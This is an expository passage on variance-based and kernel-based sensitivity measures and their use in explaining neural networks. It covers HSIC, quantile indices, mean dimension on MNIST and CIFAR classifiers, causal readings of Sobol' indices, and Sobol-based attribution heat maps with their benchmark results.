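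HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[ E[k(X, X′) | X] E[l(Y, Y′) | Y] ]

If both kernels are plain products, xx′ and yy′, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) reduces to the squared covariance of X and Y. With Gaussian kernels, it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

An analyst can compute HSIC for every input from a single ordinary sample, and the output can be anything that has a suitable kernel. The 2023 paper *Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* treats outputs that are sets, such as the region where a quantity exceeds a limit. But a raw HSIC value has no natural unit. Da Veiga proves that HSIC splits exactly into main effects and interactions if the inputs are independent and the input kernels have a special form that averages to zero. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity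 analysis of models*, use similar kernels for correlated inputs. They divide by the HSIC of all the inputs together, which gives first-order and total indices between 0 and 1 but no additive split. They count this range as an advantage over Sobol' indices when inputs are correlated, but S_i and S_Ti, defined by conditional variances, also stay between 0 and 1.

Da Veiga's other kernel index is closer to pick-freeze. Let Y and Y′ be two outputs that share only X_i, and let Y* be an unrelated output:

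index of X_i = (E[l(Y, Y′)] − E[l(Y, Y*)]) / (E[l(Y, Y)] − E[l(Y, Y*)])

With the kernel yy′, this index is exactly the first-order Sobol' index. With a Gaussian kernel, the result can depend almost entirely on the bandwidth σ. In the rare-event example, X2 gets 92 per cent with σ = 1,000 and 0.2 per cent with σ = 1. A common default sets σ to the median distance between samples, which is about 0.3 for this output, so an analyst who used it would determine X2's share without realising it.

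Each switch of the staircase light matters, but its first-order Cramér-von Mises index, delta and HSIC are all zero. A zero on these measures therefore doesn't show that an input is unimportant, although Gamboa and colleagues say it does for the Cramér-von Mises index, and Larsen and Alexanderian read an HSIC of zero in a similar way. All three measures do detect an input that changes only the spread of Y, such as X3 in the Ishigami function. Detecting a pure interaction like the light's still requires a total-order index, which the Cramér-von Mises and kernel families also have.

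### Quantiles and tails

An engineer may care only about whether the output exceeds a safety limit t. The simplest approach is to replace Y by a variable that is 1 if Y > t and 0 otherwise, and to compute its Sobol' indices. The first-order index is

S_i = Var(P(Y > t | X_i)) / (P(Y > t)(1 − P(Y > t)))

Sobol' indices can also exactly divide the variance of whether an event happens, instead of the variance of an amount. Suppose the commuter misses a meeting if the delay is more than 5 minutes, which happens only when the train is late and the crossing is closed. The train and the crossing then each have a first-order index of 1/3, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/3.

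When the question is whether the output exceeds a limit t, interactions tend to dominate if t is far out in the tail. For the sum of two independent standard normals, each input has a first-order index of 0.33 when t is the median. When only 1 per cent of outputs exceed t, each input has an index of about 0.12, and the interaction has 0.76. Exceeding a high limit usually takes two fairly high inputs, so neither one alone predicts it well. Estimates also become noisier, because only one run in a hundred exceeds the limit.

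In 2016, Fort and colleagues proposed a different index for analysts who want to predict a quantile. For the α-quantile, each unit of underestimation adds α to the loss and each unit of overestimation adds 1 − α. The index is the relative reduction in the minimum expected loss from learning X_i. If the loss is squared error instead, this reduction is the first-order Sobol' index. For the median, the loss is proportional to the absolute error, and X2 in the rare-event example has an index of 4 per cent.

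| Measure | X1 | X2 (rare jump) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Index for the median (absolute error) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Cramér-von Mises index | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |
| Delta | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Sobol' index of the event Y > 50 | 0 | 1 |

Quantile indices have a clear meaning, but they don't divide the total into shares that add up. For the sum of two independent standard normals, learning either input reduces the expected loss by 29 per cent, whichever quantile the analyst chooses, and learning both reduces it by 100 per cent. The individual reductions fall short of the total even though the function has no interactions. Gamboa and colleagues also report that the estimators need a great deal of computation.

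### Outputs with many components

A classifier returns a score for each class, and a simulation may return a curve. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, add up the variances across the components before dividing:

S_i = (the sum over j of Var(E[Y_j | X_i])) / (the sum over j of Var(Y_j))

The generalized Sobol' index for a vector output is the average of its components' indices, weighted by their variances. The shares for main effects and interactions still add up to 1, and pick-freeze estimation still works. Rotating the output, or multiplying all its components by the same number, leaves the index unchanged. Within the family of weighted sums considered, no other choice of weights gives an index that is unchanged by rotation.

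Changing the units of one output component changes the combined indices. Suppose a simulation returns its two inputs unchanged, a displacement X1 in metres and a temperature X2 in degrees, each with variance 1. Each input then has a combined index of 0.5. If the displacement is in centimetres instead, the index of X1 rises to 0.9999. Dividing each component by its standard deviation avoids this, but a component that barely varies then counts as much as any other.

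Indices computed on a single summary of the output's components can also differ from the combined indices. In one example, the model returns the coordinates of a point whose distance from the origin is X1 (0 to 10) and whose angle is X2 (0 to 90 degrees). The combined indices are 0.52 for the distance and 0.36 for the angle. For the squared length of the output, the angle's index is 0, because that length depends only on the distance.

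For a curve, the combined index uses variances summed over all the time points, so a short period of large swings can outweigh a long quiet one. Plotting a separate index for each time shows when each input matters. Collins and colleagues describe the usual shortcut of replacing the curve with a few principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the time points that capture most of the variance. Because rotating the output into principal components doesn't change the combined index, dropping components that hold 1 per cent of the total variance changes it by about 0.01 at most.

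If the output is a class rather than a score, the analyst can code it as one 0-or-1 variable per class and use the same formula. The combined index then compares how often two runs land in different classes. If two unrelated runs do so two thirds of the time, and two runs that share only X_i do so one third of the time, the index of X_i is 1 − (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5.

Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux compared the combined index with the Cramér-von Mises index on a medical decision model. The model has seven uncertain inputs and returns the expected health of patients under four ways of managing suspected giant cell arthritis, an inflammation of the arteries. With a sample size of 10,000, both indices ranked the inputs in the same order. The probability of severe complications came first, at 0.38 on the combined index and 0.35 on the Cramér-von Mises index. The burden of the steroid treatment came second,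 at 0.32 and 0.11, so the indices can give very different values even when their rankings agree.

### The case for variance

Both Sobol' indices can be converted into squared prediction errors, so an analyst can use them to decide which inputs to measure or leave out. A delta of 0.5 or an HSIC of 0.02 has no comparable use. Quantile indices can guide the same decisions using a different kind of error, but they take more computation.

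Variance also has the only split here in which zero interaction means that the inputs' effects add up on the analyst's chosen scale. The Cramér-von Mises and Gaussian-kernel splits are exact too, but they apply to transformed outputs, so their interaction terms can be nonzero even when the model only adds the inputs' effects.

According to Borgonovo, variance is enough to describe a decision-maker's uncertainty when the output is normally distributed or when the decision-maker's utility, the value they put on each outcome, is a quadratic function. In other cases, the choice of measure probably matters most for ranking the important inputs. In the examples in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance* (Borgonovo, 2006), variance-based measures and measures based on the whole distribution agreed on which inputs were unimportant but ranked the important ones differently.

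An analyst who has already estimated the first-order Sobol' indices by pick-freeze needs only another N runs to add the Cramér-von Mises indices, and the rank-based estimator estimates both from one ordinary sample. If an input has a large Sobol' index but a tiny Cramér-von Mises index, the analyst should look at the runs with the most extreme outputs before reporting either.

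## What do they show about the inputs a neural network uses?

Sobol' indices show which inputs affect a network's output, and how much of the effect comes from interactions between inputs, for the input distribution the analyst chooses. Networks suit the method because an analyst can run them millions of times on any input. In tests where the true indices are known, those computed from small networks come close to them. Images and medical records are harder because their inputs are correlated, yet most studies sample them independently.

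### Networks trained on known functions

A simple check is to train a network on data from a formula and compare the network's indices with the formula's exact ones. Vannucci did this in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), using 1,000 random points from the Ishigami function. Vannucci estimated the first-order indices by nested simulation on the trained models, with 1,000 other points for each fixed value of an input. The table gives the means over 500 repetitions.

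| Input | Exact first-order index | Neural network | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.432 |
| X2 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The network had a single hidden layer of 10 units, and its estimates are close. The random forest puts X1 and X2 in the wrong order, although Vannucci describes the ranking as correct for every type of model. The forest's indices are less accurate because it approximates the formula less well.

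*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* reports a similar test with a larger network and 48,000 training points. Mean dimension is the average number of inputs in an ANOVA term, weighted by the term's variance. The network's mean dimension averaged 1.241 over 20 repetitions, close to the exact value of 1.244, and adding seven irrelevant inputs hardly changed the result. A second network was trained to imitate Level E, a simulator of radioactive leakage from a waste store, using 50,000 runs with 12 independent inputs. Its largest total-order indices were 0.66 for the flow of the receiving stream and 0.63 for the water velocity in the first rock layer, in line with earlier results from the simulator itself.

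### A digit classifier with 784 inputs

Hoyt and Owen studied a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 × 28 pixels. The network has one convolutional layer, which scans the image with 28 small filters, followed by a layer of 128 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. They trained it on 60,000 images, and it classified 98.5 per cent of the other 10,000 correctly.

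The indices require independent inputs, so Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel independently. They used 13 distributions: black or white with equal chance, a uniformly random grey, the pixel's values across all the images, and, for each of the ten digits, the pixel's values across the images of that digit. They then added up the 784 total-order indices to get the mean dimension.

The usual design compares one random image with 784 copies, each with a different pixel redrawn. If the first image happens to give an unusual output, all 784 differences are large together, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. For a product of 784 independent standard normal inputs, this makes the variance of the estimate about 520 times as large as with separate pairs of runs. Hoyt and Owen therefore used winding stairs, a method that redraws one pixel at a time, keeping the earlier changes, and compares each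 image with the one before it. It takes the same number of runs as the usual design and had a smaller error in every comparison they made. For each distribution, the final estimates used one or two million sequences of 785 images, or at least 785 million runs.

The table gives the range of mean dimensions over the ten outputs, before and after softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

| How each pixel is drawn | Before softmax | After softmax |
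| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or white | 1.66–1.79 | 8.67–18.69, and 936 for the digit 1 |
| Random grey | 1.61–1.71 | 5.61–9.90, and 4,109 for the digit 1 |
| From all images | 1.70–1.90 | 3.43–8.77 |
| From images of one digit (ten distributions) | 1.35–1.92 | 2.83–36.12 |

A mean dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, so the estimates of 936 and 4,109 are impossible. Calculating the mean dimension involves dividing by the output's variance. The probability of a 1 hardly varies on images of random noise, so a small error in estimating its variance makes the result far too large. Of the other 128 estimates after softmax, 123 lie between 3 and 20. They are lowest, from 2.88 to 4.20, for the probability of the digit that supplied the pixel values.

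Softmax raises the mean dimension because it exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 small, independent normal effects, which gives it a mean dimension of 1. By Hoyt and Owen's formula for products, the exponential of the score has a mean dimension of about 4 if the score's standard deviation is 2, and about 16 if the standard deviation is 4. This is only a rough guide, because softmax also divides by the sum of the ten exponentials. But it suggests that the mean dimension measured after softmax partly reflects how widely the scores vary, as well as how the network combines pixels.

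### What a low mean dimension supports

Every interaction involves at least two inputs, so if main effects account for a share S of the variance, the mean dimension is at least S + 2(1 − S). This means S is at least 2 minus the mean dimension. With a mean dimension of 1.35, main effects account for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the score. With 1.92, the lower bound is only 8 per cent, and pair interactions could account for the rest. In both cases, interactions of 100 or more pixels account for less than 1 per cent. Hoyt and Owen conclude that the scores depend mostly on low-order terms, and these mean dimensions support that conclusion for the distributions they used.

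The digit classifier's mean dimension of 1.35 to 1.92 is about what an untrained network might give, so we can't conclude that training produced this simplicity. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* also tested an untrained network with random weights on 200 independent normal inputs. Its mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and 1.05 with tanh units, which squash values smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. A single ReLU unit applied to the sum of very many small, independent normal inputs has a mean dimension of about 1.47, however many inputs there are.

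We can also learn little about real digits from these results, because images made of independently drawn pixels look like noise or a blurred smudge. Suppose a unit switches on only when ten neighbouring pixels are all lit, and each pixel is lit in 20 per cent of images. The unit switches on about once in ten million images if the pixels are independent, but in 20 per cent of images if a pen stroke lights all ten or none. An interaction that decides many real classifications could therefore contribute almost nothing to the variance that Hoyt and Owen measured.

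They acknowledge that real images occupy only a tiny part of the input space and that a way to avoid the independence assumption would be valuable. They also find it reassuring that 13 distributions gave similar results before softmax. I am less reassured, because all 13 draw the pixels independently.

### When a pixel means the same thing in every image

Hoyt and Owen also mapped the indices of each pixel. With pixel values drawn from images of zeros, the total-order map for the probability of a 0 has a bright spot just left of the centre. The first-order map lacks this spot, so these pixels matter mainly through interactions. The same region is bright for the digits 2 and 8, and Hoyt and Owen think the network uses it to tell them apart from 0. The spot is fainter before softmax, so softmax creates much of the interaction.

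These maps make sense because every MNIST digit is scaled and centred, so the middle pixel is inside the loop of nearly every 0. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel could show a cat's ear in one image and sky in the next, and its index would average over both.

*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* contains maps of this kind for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For three different networks, pixels near the centre had the most effect and pixels near the border had almost none. This probably reflects where photographers put their subjects more than what the networks recognise.

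One way round the problem is to choose inputs that have the same meaning for every image. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) calculated Sobol' indices for three image classifiers, using as inputs the settings of image augmentations (deliberate changes such as shifting an image or altering its colours). There are only a few settings, and the analyst can draw them independently, so the standard theory applies. However, the indices measure how sensitive the network is to these changes, not which parts of the image it uses.

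### Comparing networks by mean dimension

Photographs have strongly correlated pixels, so *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* uses their principal components, which are uncorrelated, as the inputs. A layer added in front of the trained network converts the components back into pixels. This leaves the network's output for every real image unchanged, but lets the analyst replace one component at a time with its value from another image. The output is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

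| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 (a few layers) | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 (121 layers) | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 (101 layers) | 7.91 | 19.2% |

The mean dimension rose during training and then levelled off. In a separate series of ResNets it was 6.14 with 18 layers, 6.29 with 34, 7.65 with 50, 8.06 with 101 and 7.80 with 152. The test error stayed between 21 and 22.4 per cent throughout, so a higher mean dimension didn't bring better accuracy. ResNet-101 appears in both comparisons, with mean dimensions of 7.91 and 8.06 and test errors of 19.2 and 21.2 per cent, so differences as small as the one between 18 and 34 layers are probably noise.

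The gap between LeNet-5 and the deeper networks is much larger than this noise. But its size is hard to interpret, because uncorrelated components can still depend on each other, and replacing one of them can produce an image unlike any photograph. The numbers also measure interactions between components that each cover the whole image, so they aren't comparable with Hoyt and Owen's.

### Networks that read patient records

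Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, analysed a small network with one hidden layer of 10 units that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. They trained it on 500 patients, and it classified 82.5 per cent of 200 others correctly. They estimated first-order, second-order and total-order indices with samples of 128 to 65,536 quasi-random points, and the confidence intervals were narrow only for the larger samples.

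Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices, though Miao and Matveev give the values only as charts. They then retrained the network on four inputs at a time. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and about 69 per cent with the other four. With 200 test patients, the standard error of an accuracy near 80 per cent is about 3 points, so the drop to 69 per cent is probably real, but it is unclear whether the difference between 80 and 82.5 per cent is.

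They don't discuss correlations between the measurements, and the standard sampling design in SALib, the software they used, draws each input independently. Their indices therefore don't account for the correlations in the table. Some of the sampled patients would be 21 years old with ten pregnancies. The retraining test is better evidence because it uses only real patients.

Vannucci's analysis of blood pressure in 4,178 people shows how much an index can depend on the model. Each model used the same eight measurements, and Vannucci averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Age had by far the largest first-order index in every model, but the index was 0.57 for a neural network, 0.64 for a random forest and 0.40 for boosted trees. The calculation also combined values of correlated inputs as if the inputs were independent.

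Sobol' indices measure how much each input affects the network's output, and a network can predict diabetes well from measurements that don't cause it. The indices alone therefore don't establish Miao and Matveev's conclusion that glucose, body mass index and age are key factors influencing the disease.

### When is a share of variance a share of causal influence?

An analyst can set any of the network's inputs to any value and observe the output, so total-order indices with independent redraws measure the causal effects of these interventions on the network. Drawing causal conclusions about the world outside the network requires more conditions to hold.

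Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, call inputs causally independent if they are statistically independent and have no effect on each other. They start from studies of twins. Suppose a trait Y depends on genes G and environment E, which are causally independent. Imagine a twin with the same environment and a fresh draw of genes, G′. The share of variance due to genes is then

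Var(Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E)) / (2 Var(Y))

This is Jansen's formula for the total-order index, so the index is a share of causal influence if the inputs are causally independent and the function describes how the outcome really comes about.

A trained network often fails the last condition. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts patients' recovery times. If doctors give the sickest patients the most aggressive treatment, the network may learn a function in which aggressive treatment lengthens recovery. Drawing the inputs independently when calculating the indices doesn't correct this, because the error is already in the learned function.

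Inputs that affect each other raise a separate problem. In one of Vannucci's simulations, six independent inputs, X1 to X6, each with variance 1, affect a seventh, and only the seventh affects the outcome directly:

X7 = 0.7 (X1 + … + X6) + noise

Y = 3 X7 + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. The table gives the exact values for a network that has learned 3 X7 perfectly.

| Measure | Each of X1 to X6 | X7 |
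| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order or total-order index, drawing inputs independently | 0 | 1 |
| First-order index, with the real correlations | 0.12 | 1 |
| Total-order index, with the real correlations | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share due to the input's own variation | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Vannucci's trained networks gave about 0 for X1 to X6 and 1.09 for X7, close to the first row. These values are right for the function, which doesn't use X1. But X1 to X6 are causes of Y, and together they produce 75 per cent of the variance of X7. If X1 is a patient's salt intake and X7 is blood pressure, eating less salt would change Y, but editing only the salt entry in the patient's record wouldn't change the prediction.

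The last row divides the variance according to where it arises. The analyst writes each input as a function of the inputs that affect it and its own noise term, with all the noise terms independent of one another, and then calculates variance shares for the noise terms. Saha and colleagues explain the idea with a relay race. If runner A hands over late, and B hands over later still, B is responsible only for the delay that B added. Gao and Zhao use the same idea, with the example of a video and an unauthorised copy of it. The copy has no variation of its own, so its share is 0 and the original's is 1, whereas a Shapley effect would give each half the credit because the two are identical.

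The two methods credit inputs differently for interactions. When the inputs are independent, Saha and colleagues' main measure is the Shapley effect, while Gao and Zhao's is the total-order index. In the staircase light example, the two switches act only through their interaction, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5 and a total-order index of 1. Knowing the causal graph therefore isn't enough to determine how much credit each cause should get.

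Both methods need a graph showing which inputs affect which, and the data usually can't confirm that graph. Saha and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded variable affects several inputs at once. Gao and Zhao point out that even a correct graph may not determine the shares, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a cause. To get a single answer, they assume that the people who would have the highest outcomes under one value of a cause would also have the highest under any other.

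Saha and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, car fuel consumption data and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. They trained a generative model to recover the noise terms and then estimated the shares with Jansen's formula. To compare explanations, they set the inputs that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured how much the network's output changed, so a smaller change is better. On the COMPAS data, the change was 0.52 for their method and 0.55 for permutation importance. On the fuel data, it was 0.25 for their method and 0.27 for the best alternative. Nearly all the methods tied on the simulated data.

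These gains are small, and the test measures what the network responds to, not what causes the outcome. Saha and colleagues also think it is correct that one simulated input, W, got almost no credit, because W affects the outcome only through other inputs. By their own definition, this reason is insufficient, because X1 to X6 also act only through another input, yet they account for most of the variance.

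## Can they explain a single prediction?

Sobol' indices describe how an output varies, so an analyst can apply them to a single image by damaging it at random and treating the amount of damage in each region as an input. The indices then measure how much the network's score depends on each region when the image is damaged in that way. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to build an attribution method, which scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction. It matched or beat most other methods on the main tests of the time. But its heat maps depend on how the analyst damages the image, and those tests also damage images, so they favour methods that do it in a similar way.

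### From one image to a heat map

The method divides the image into a grid of 11 × 11 cells and gives each cell a mask strength M_i between 0 and 1. A strength of 1 leaves the cell unchanged, a strength of 0 replaces it with a baseline value μ, such as black or grey, and values in between blend the two:

new pixel = M_i × old pixel + (1 − M_i) × μ

The image is now a constant, and the model's inputs are the 121 strengths. The output is the network's score for the class that the analyst wants to explain. The analyst draws the strengths independently, so the standard theory applies exactly. The calculation then has five steps:

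1. Draw two tables of strengths, A and B, from a Sobol' sequence. Each has N = 32 rows and 121 columns.
2. Make the 121 mixed tables, one for each cell, as in ordinary pick-freeze.
3. Apply each row of strengths to the image and run the network on the result. There are 123 tables of 32 rows, so this takes 3,936 runs.
4. Estimate each cell's total-order index with Jansen's formula.
5. Enlarge the 11 × 11 grid of indices to the size of the image, interpolating between cells, and colour it as a heat map.

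The grid keeps the number of runs manageable, since the same design with one mask for each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph would take 1.6 million runs. But each cell is about 20 pixels wide, so the heat map can't locate anything smaller, and its smooth contours come from the interpolation. A successor published in 2022 scores the regions with a kernel measure of dependence instead of a variance share.

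Fel and colleagues compare the first-order and total-order maps for a photograph of a lynx and conclude that the tips of the ears matter only when an eye is also visible. The maps support the claim that the ear tips interact with something, but showing that it is the eye would require the second-order indices.

### How it scored in 2021

The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with grey, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and tracks the network's score for the class. The result is the average score during this process, so lower is better. Fel and colleagues ran the test on four convolutional networks, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

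| Ranking method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total-order indices | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Total-order indices with a sign | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| First-order indices | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
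| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. Like the Sobol' method, it needs only the network's outputs, so both work on networks available only through a web service. Total-order indices scored better than RISE on all four networks with about half as many runs. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one, so it needs access to the network's internals. It scored worse than total-order indices by 0.002 on ResNet50V2 and better on the other three networks.

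The occlusion row looks wrong. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the score, so it should at least beat a random order, but it did much worse on every network. The test may have applied it incorrectly.

The pointing game tests whether the hottest pixel lies inside a box people drew around the object. The table gives the percentage of hits on two photograph collections, Pascal VOC and COCO, and the time per image on ResNet50.

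| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total-order indices | 87.7 | 89.6 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 6.4 |
| Total-order indices with a sign | 89.8 | 86.7 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 0.015 |
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 | – |

Grad-CAM, which uses the activations and derivatives of the last convolutional layer, did about as well as total-order indices in a tiny fraction of the time. An analyst with access to the internals of a convolutional network therefore gains little in this test from running it thousands of times. The test also assumes that the network relies on the same parts of an image as people do. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heat map would score lower for showing that.

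Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly the heat maps settle. They used a 7 × 7 grid and 500 images, and treated each method's map after 10,000 runs as final. The rank correlation with the final map was 0.8 for the Sobol' method and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 runs, and 0.97 and 0.73 after 7,000. These correlations measure stability, since each method is compared only with itself, and a map can settle quickly on a misleading answer. But a map that settles quickly needs fewer runs. On ResNet50V2 the deletion score was 0.151 with 492 runs, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with the default 3,936, so an analyst could halve the default with little change in the score.

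### Do regions interact, or are the estimates noisy?

On ResNet50V2, total-order indices scored 0.121 and first-order indices 0.170. Fel and colleagues take this gap as evidence that a good explanation has to include interactions between regions, but noise could also produce it.

Suppose the score is a plain sum of the 121 mask strengths. There are no interactions, so each cell's first-order and total-order indices are both 1/121, or 0.008. With 32 random rows, the standard error of Jansen's total-order estimate is about 0.002, which is small enough to tell an important cell from an irrelevant one. The standard error of the first-order estimate is about 0.25, thirty times the index, because its formula compares two runs that differ in the other 120 cells, while the total-order formula compares two runs that differ in a single cell. Most of the first-order error is the same for every cell,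 because all the estimates share the same rows of A and B, so it hardly affects the ranking. But the part that differs from cell to cell is about 0.03, still four times the index, so the first-order heat map would be mostly noise.

Quasi-random points may reduce these errors, but 32 points can't evenly cover a 242-dimensional space. Comparing the two maps after both have converged would be a fairer test of whether interactions matter.

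### Giving the index a sign

A variance share can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the analyst asks why the network answered "cat". If covering the dog raises the score for "cat", the dog contributes to the variance and appears as a hot patch on the heat map for "cat", even though its presence lowers that score.

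Fel and colleagues therefore propose a signed version:

signed index of cell i = S_Ti × the sign of (score of the whole image − score with cell i covered)

The dog's cells now get negative values and move to the bottom of the ranking. This takes one extra run per cell. Fel and colleagues recommend the signed version for photographs with several kinds of object, as in VOC and COCO, and the unsigned one for ImageNet, where most photographs have a single subject. Their results only partly support this advice. The signed version did better on VOC with VGG16 and slightly better on COCO, but almost three points worse on VOC with ResNet50.

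The sign also made the deletion score worse on all four networks. Having a single object in each photograph would explain why the sign didn't help, but not why it did harm. The harm likely arises because the sign depends on one comparison. Covering one cell of 121 may hardly change the score of a confident network, so the sign could be close to random for many cells, and a wrong sign sends an important cell to the bottom of the ranking. Occlusion relies on the same kind of comparison and did worse than a random order in the same test.

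### Why it did worse on text

A word can't be half present, so for text Fel and colleagues keep a word if its strength is above 0.5 and delete it otherwise. They tested this on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using two networks that judge whether a review is positive. One was BERT, a transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. They deleted up to 20 words per sentence in order of importance and tracked the network's score, where lower is again better.

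| Ranking method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Total-order indices with a sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Total-order indices | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best method based on derivatives | 0.682 | 0.529 |

The simplest method performed best. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the masks, which remove half of the words on average and so often remove the most important ones.

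We can see how this affects the index by working it out for on-off masks. Suppose each word stays with probability p, and write Δ_i for the change in the score when word i is removed from a given version of the text. With the other words fixed, the output takes one value with probability p and another, Δ_i away, with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)Δ_i². Averaging over the other words gives

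S_Ti = p(1 − p) E[Δ_i²] / Var(Y)

Only E[Δ_i²] differs between words, so the ranking depends on how much each word affects the output, on average, in the randomly thinned versions of the text. In the phrase "not boring", for example, removing "not" from the full text may reverse the prediction. But when p is 0.5, "boring" is missing from half of the versions, and in those "not" may have little effect.

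As p approaches 1, the thinned versions approach the full text, and Δ_i becomes the effect of removing that one word. The signed ranking then matches the ranking from removing one word at a time. Consistent with this, the signed score on BERT improved from 0.598 with half of the words kept to 0.553 with 90 per cent and 0.527 with 95 per cent, compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time. The Sobol' method therefore caught up with one-word removal by approximating it. Its scores also became harder to estimate, because at 95 per cent a given word's mask differs between A and B in fewer than one row in ten.

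Fel and colleagues expect the method to be more useful for text tasks that depend on interactions between words, but film reviews were the only text they tried.

### The baseline decides part of the answer

The image method depends on the masks in the same way, and also on the baseline. Suppose an image has a dark region with brightness 0.2 and a bright one with brightness 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the network's score is the sum of the two brightnesses. Fading a region towards a baseline μ gives its brightness a variance of (brightness − μ)²/12.

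| Baseline | Index of the dark region | Index of the bright region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black (0) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The network and the image are the same in every row. A region that already has the baseline's colour, such as a black cat with a black baseline, gets an index of exactly 0, however much the network relies on it.

The masked images are also unlike photographs. Strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1 leave each cell at half strength on average, and the chance that all 121 cells keep at least half their strength is less than one in 10³⁶. The indices therefore describe how the network responds to images whose squares are faded by different amounts, which may be quite different from how it responds to the original photograph. The cells can be blurred instead of faded, but the indices then measure the response to blurring and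 can give a different map.

Filling the gaps with realistic content can bring back the evidence that the analyst wanted to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model repaints the covered background, it paints more snow. Thomas Fel and Rémi Cadène, two of the inventors of the Sobol' attribution method, co-wrote the paper.

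### Tests that resemble the method

The deletion test also needs a baseline, the value that replaces the deleted pixels. Picard and colleagues ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet50 and over 2,000 images, and found that changing only the baseline changed the ranking of the methods. The ranking also changed on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

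With a linear model, the best possible methods can provably depend on how the test changes deleted pixels. If the test sets them to zero, the best methods include RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients. If it adds uniform noise, the best are two methods that rank pixels by the derivative alone.

For a linear model with a baseline of zero, deleting region i lowers the score by its contribution c_i, so the best deletion order starts with the largest c_i. The total-order Sobol' index is proportional to c_i², so it ranks a contribution of −2 above one of 1, even though deleting the region that contributes −2 raises the score. The signed index ranks the regions by c_i itself, which gives the optimal order. On the real networks, however, the signed version did worse than the unsigned one, so the linear case is a poor guide to them.

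A good deletion score therefore partly reflects how closely the method's way of altering the input resembles the test's. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the Sobol' method, criticizes such tests in general because a method scores better if it internally uses the same baseline as the test. Fel also writes that the choice of perturbations biases the results of attribution methods, and develops a method that bounds the network's output over a whole set of perturbations instead of sampling them.

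The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. The Sobol' method did badly on this test, scoring 0.370 on ResNet50V2 against 0.546 for RISE and 0.524 for Grad-CAM. RISE also beat it on the other three networks. Fel and colleagues give insertion less weight because it rewards exploring images far from the original. Picard and colleagues later supported this objection, finding that about 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from images unlike anything the network was trained on. But the Sobol' method's own masked images are also far from the original, so the same objection applies to the method.

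### Transformers and language models

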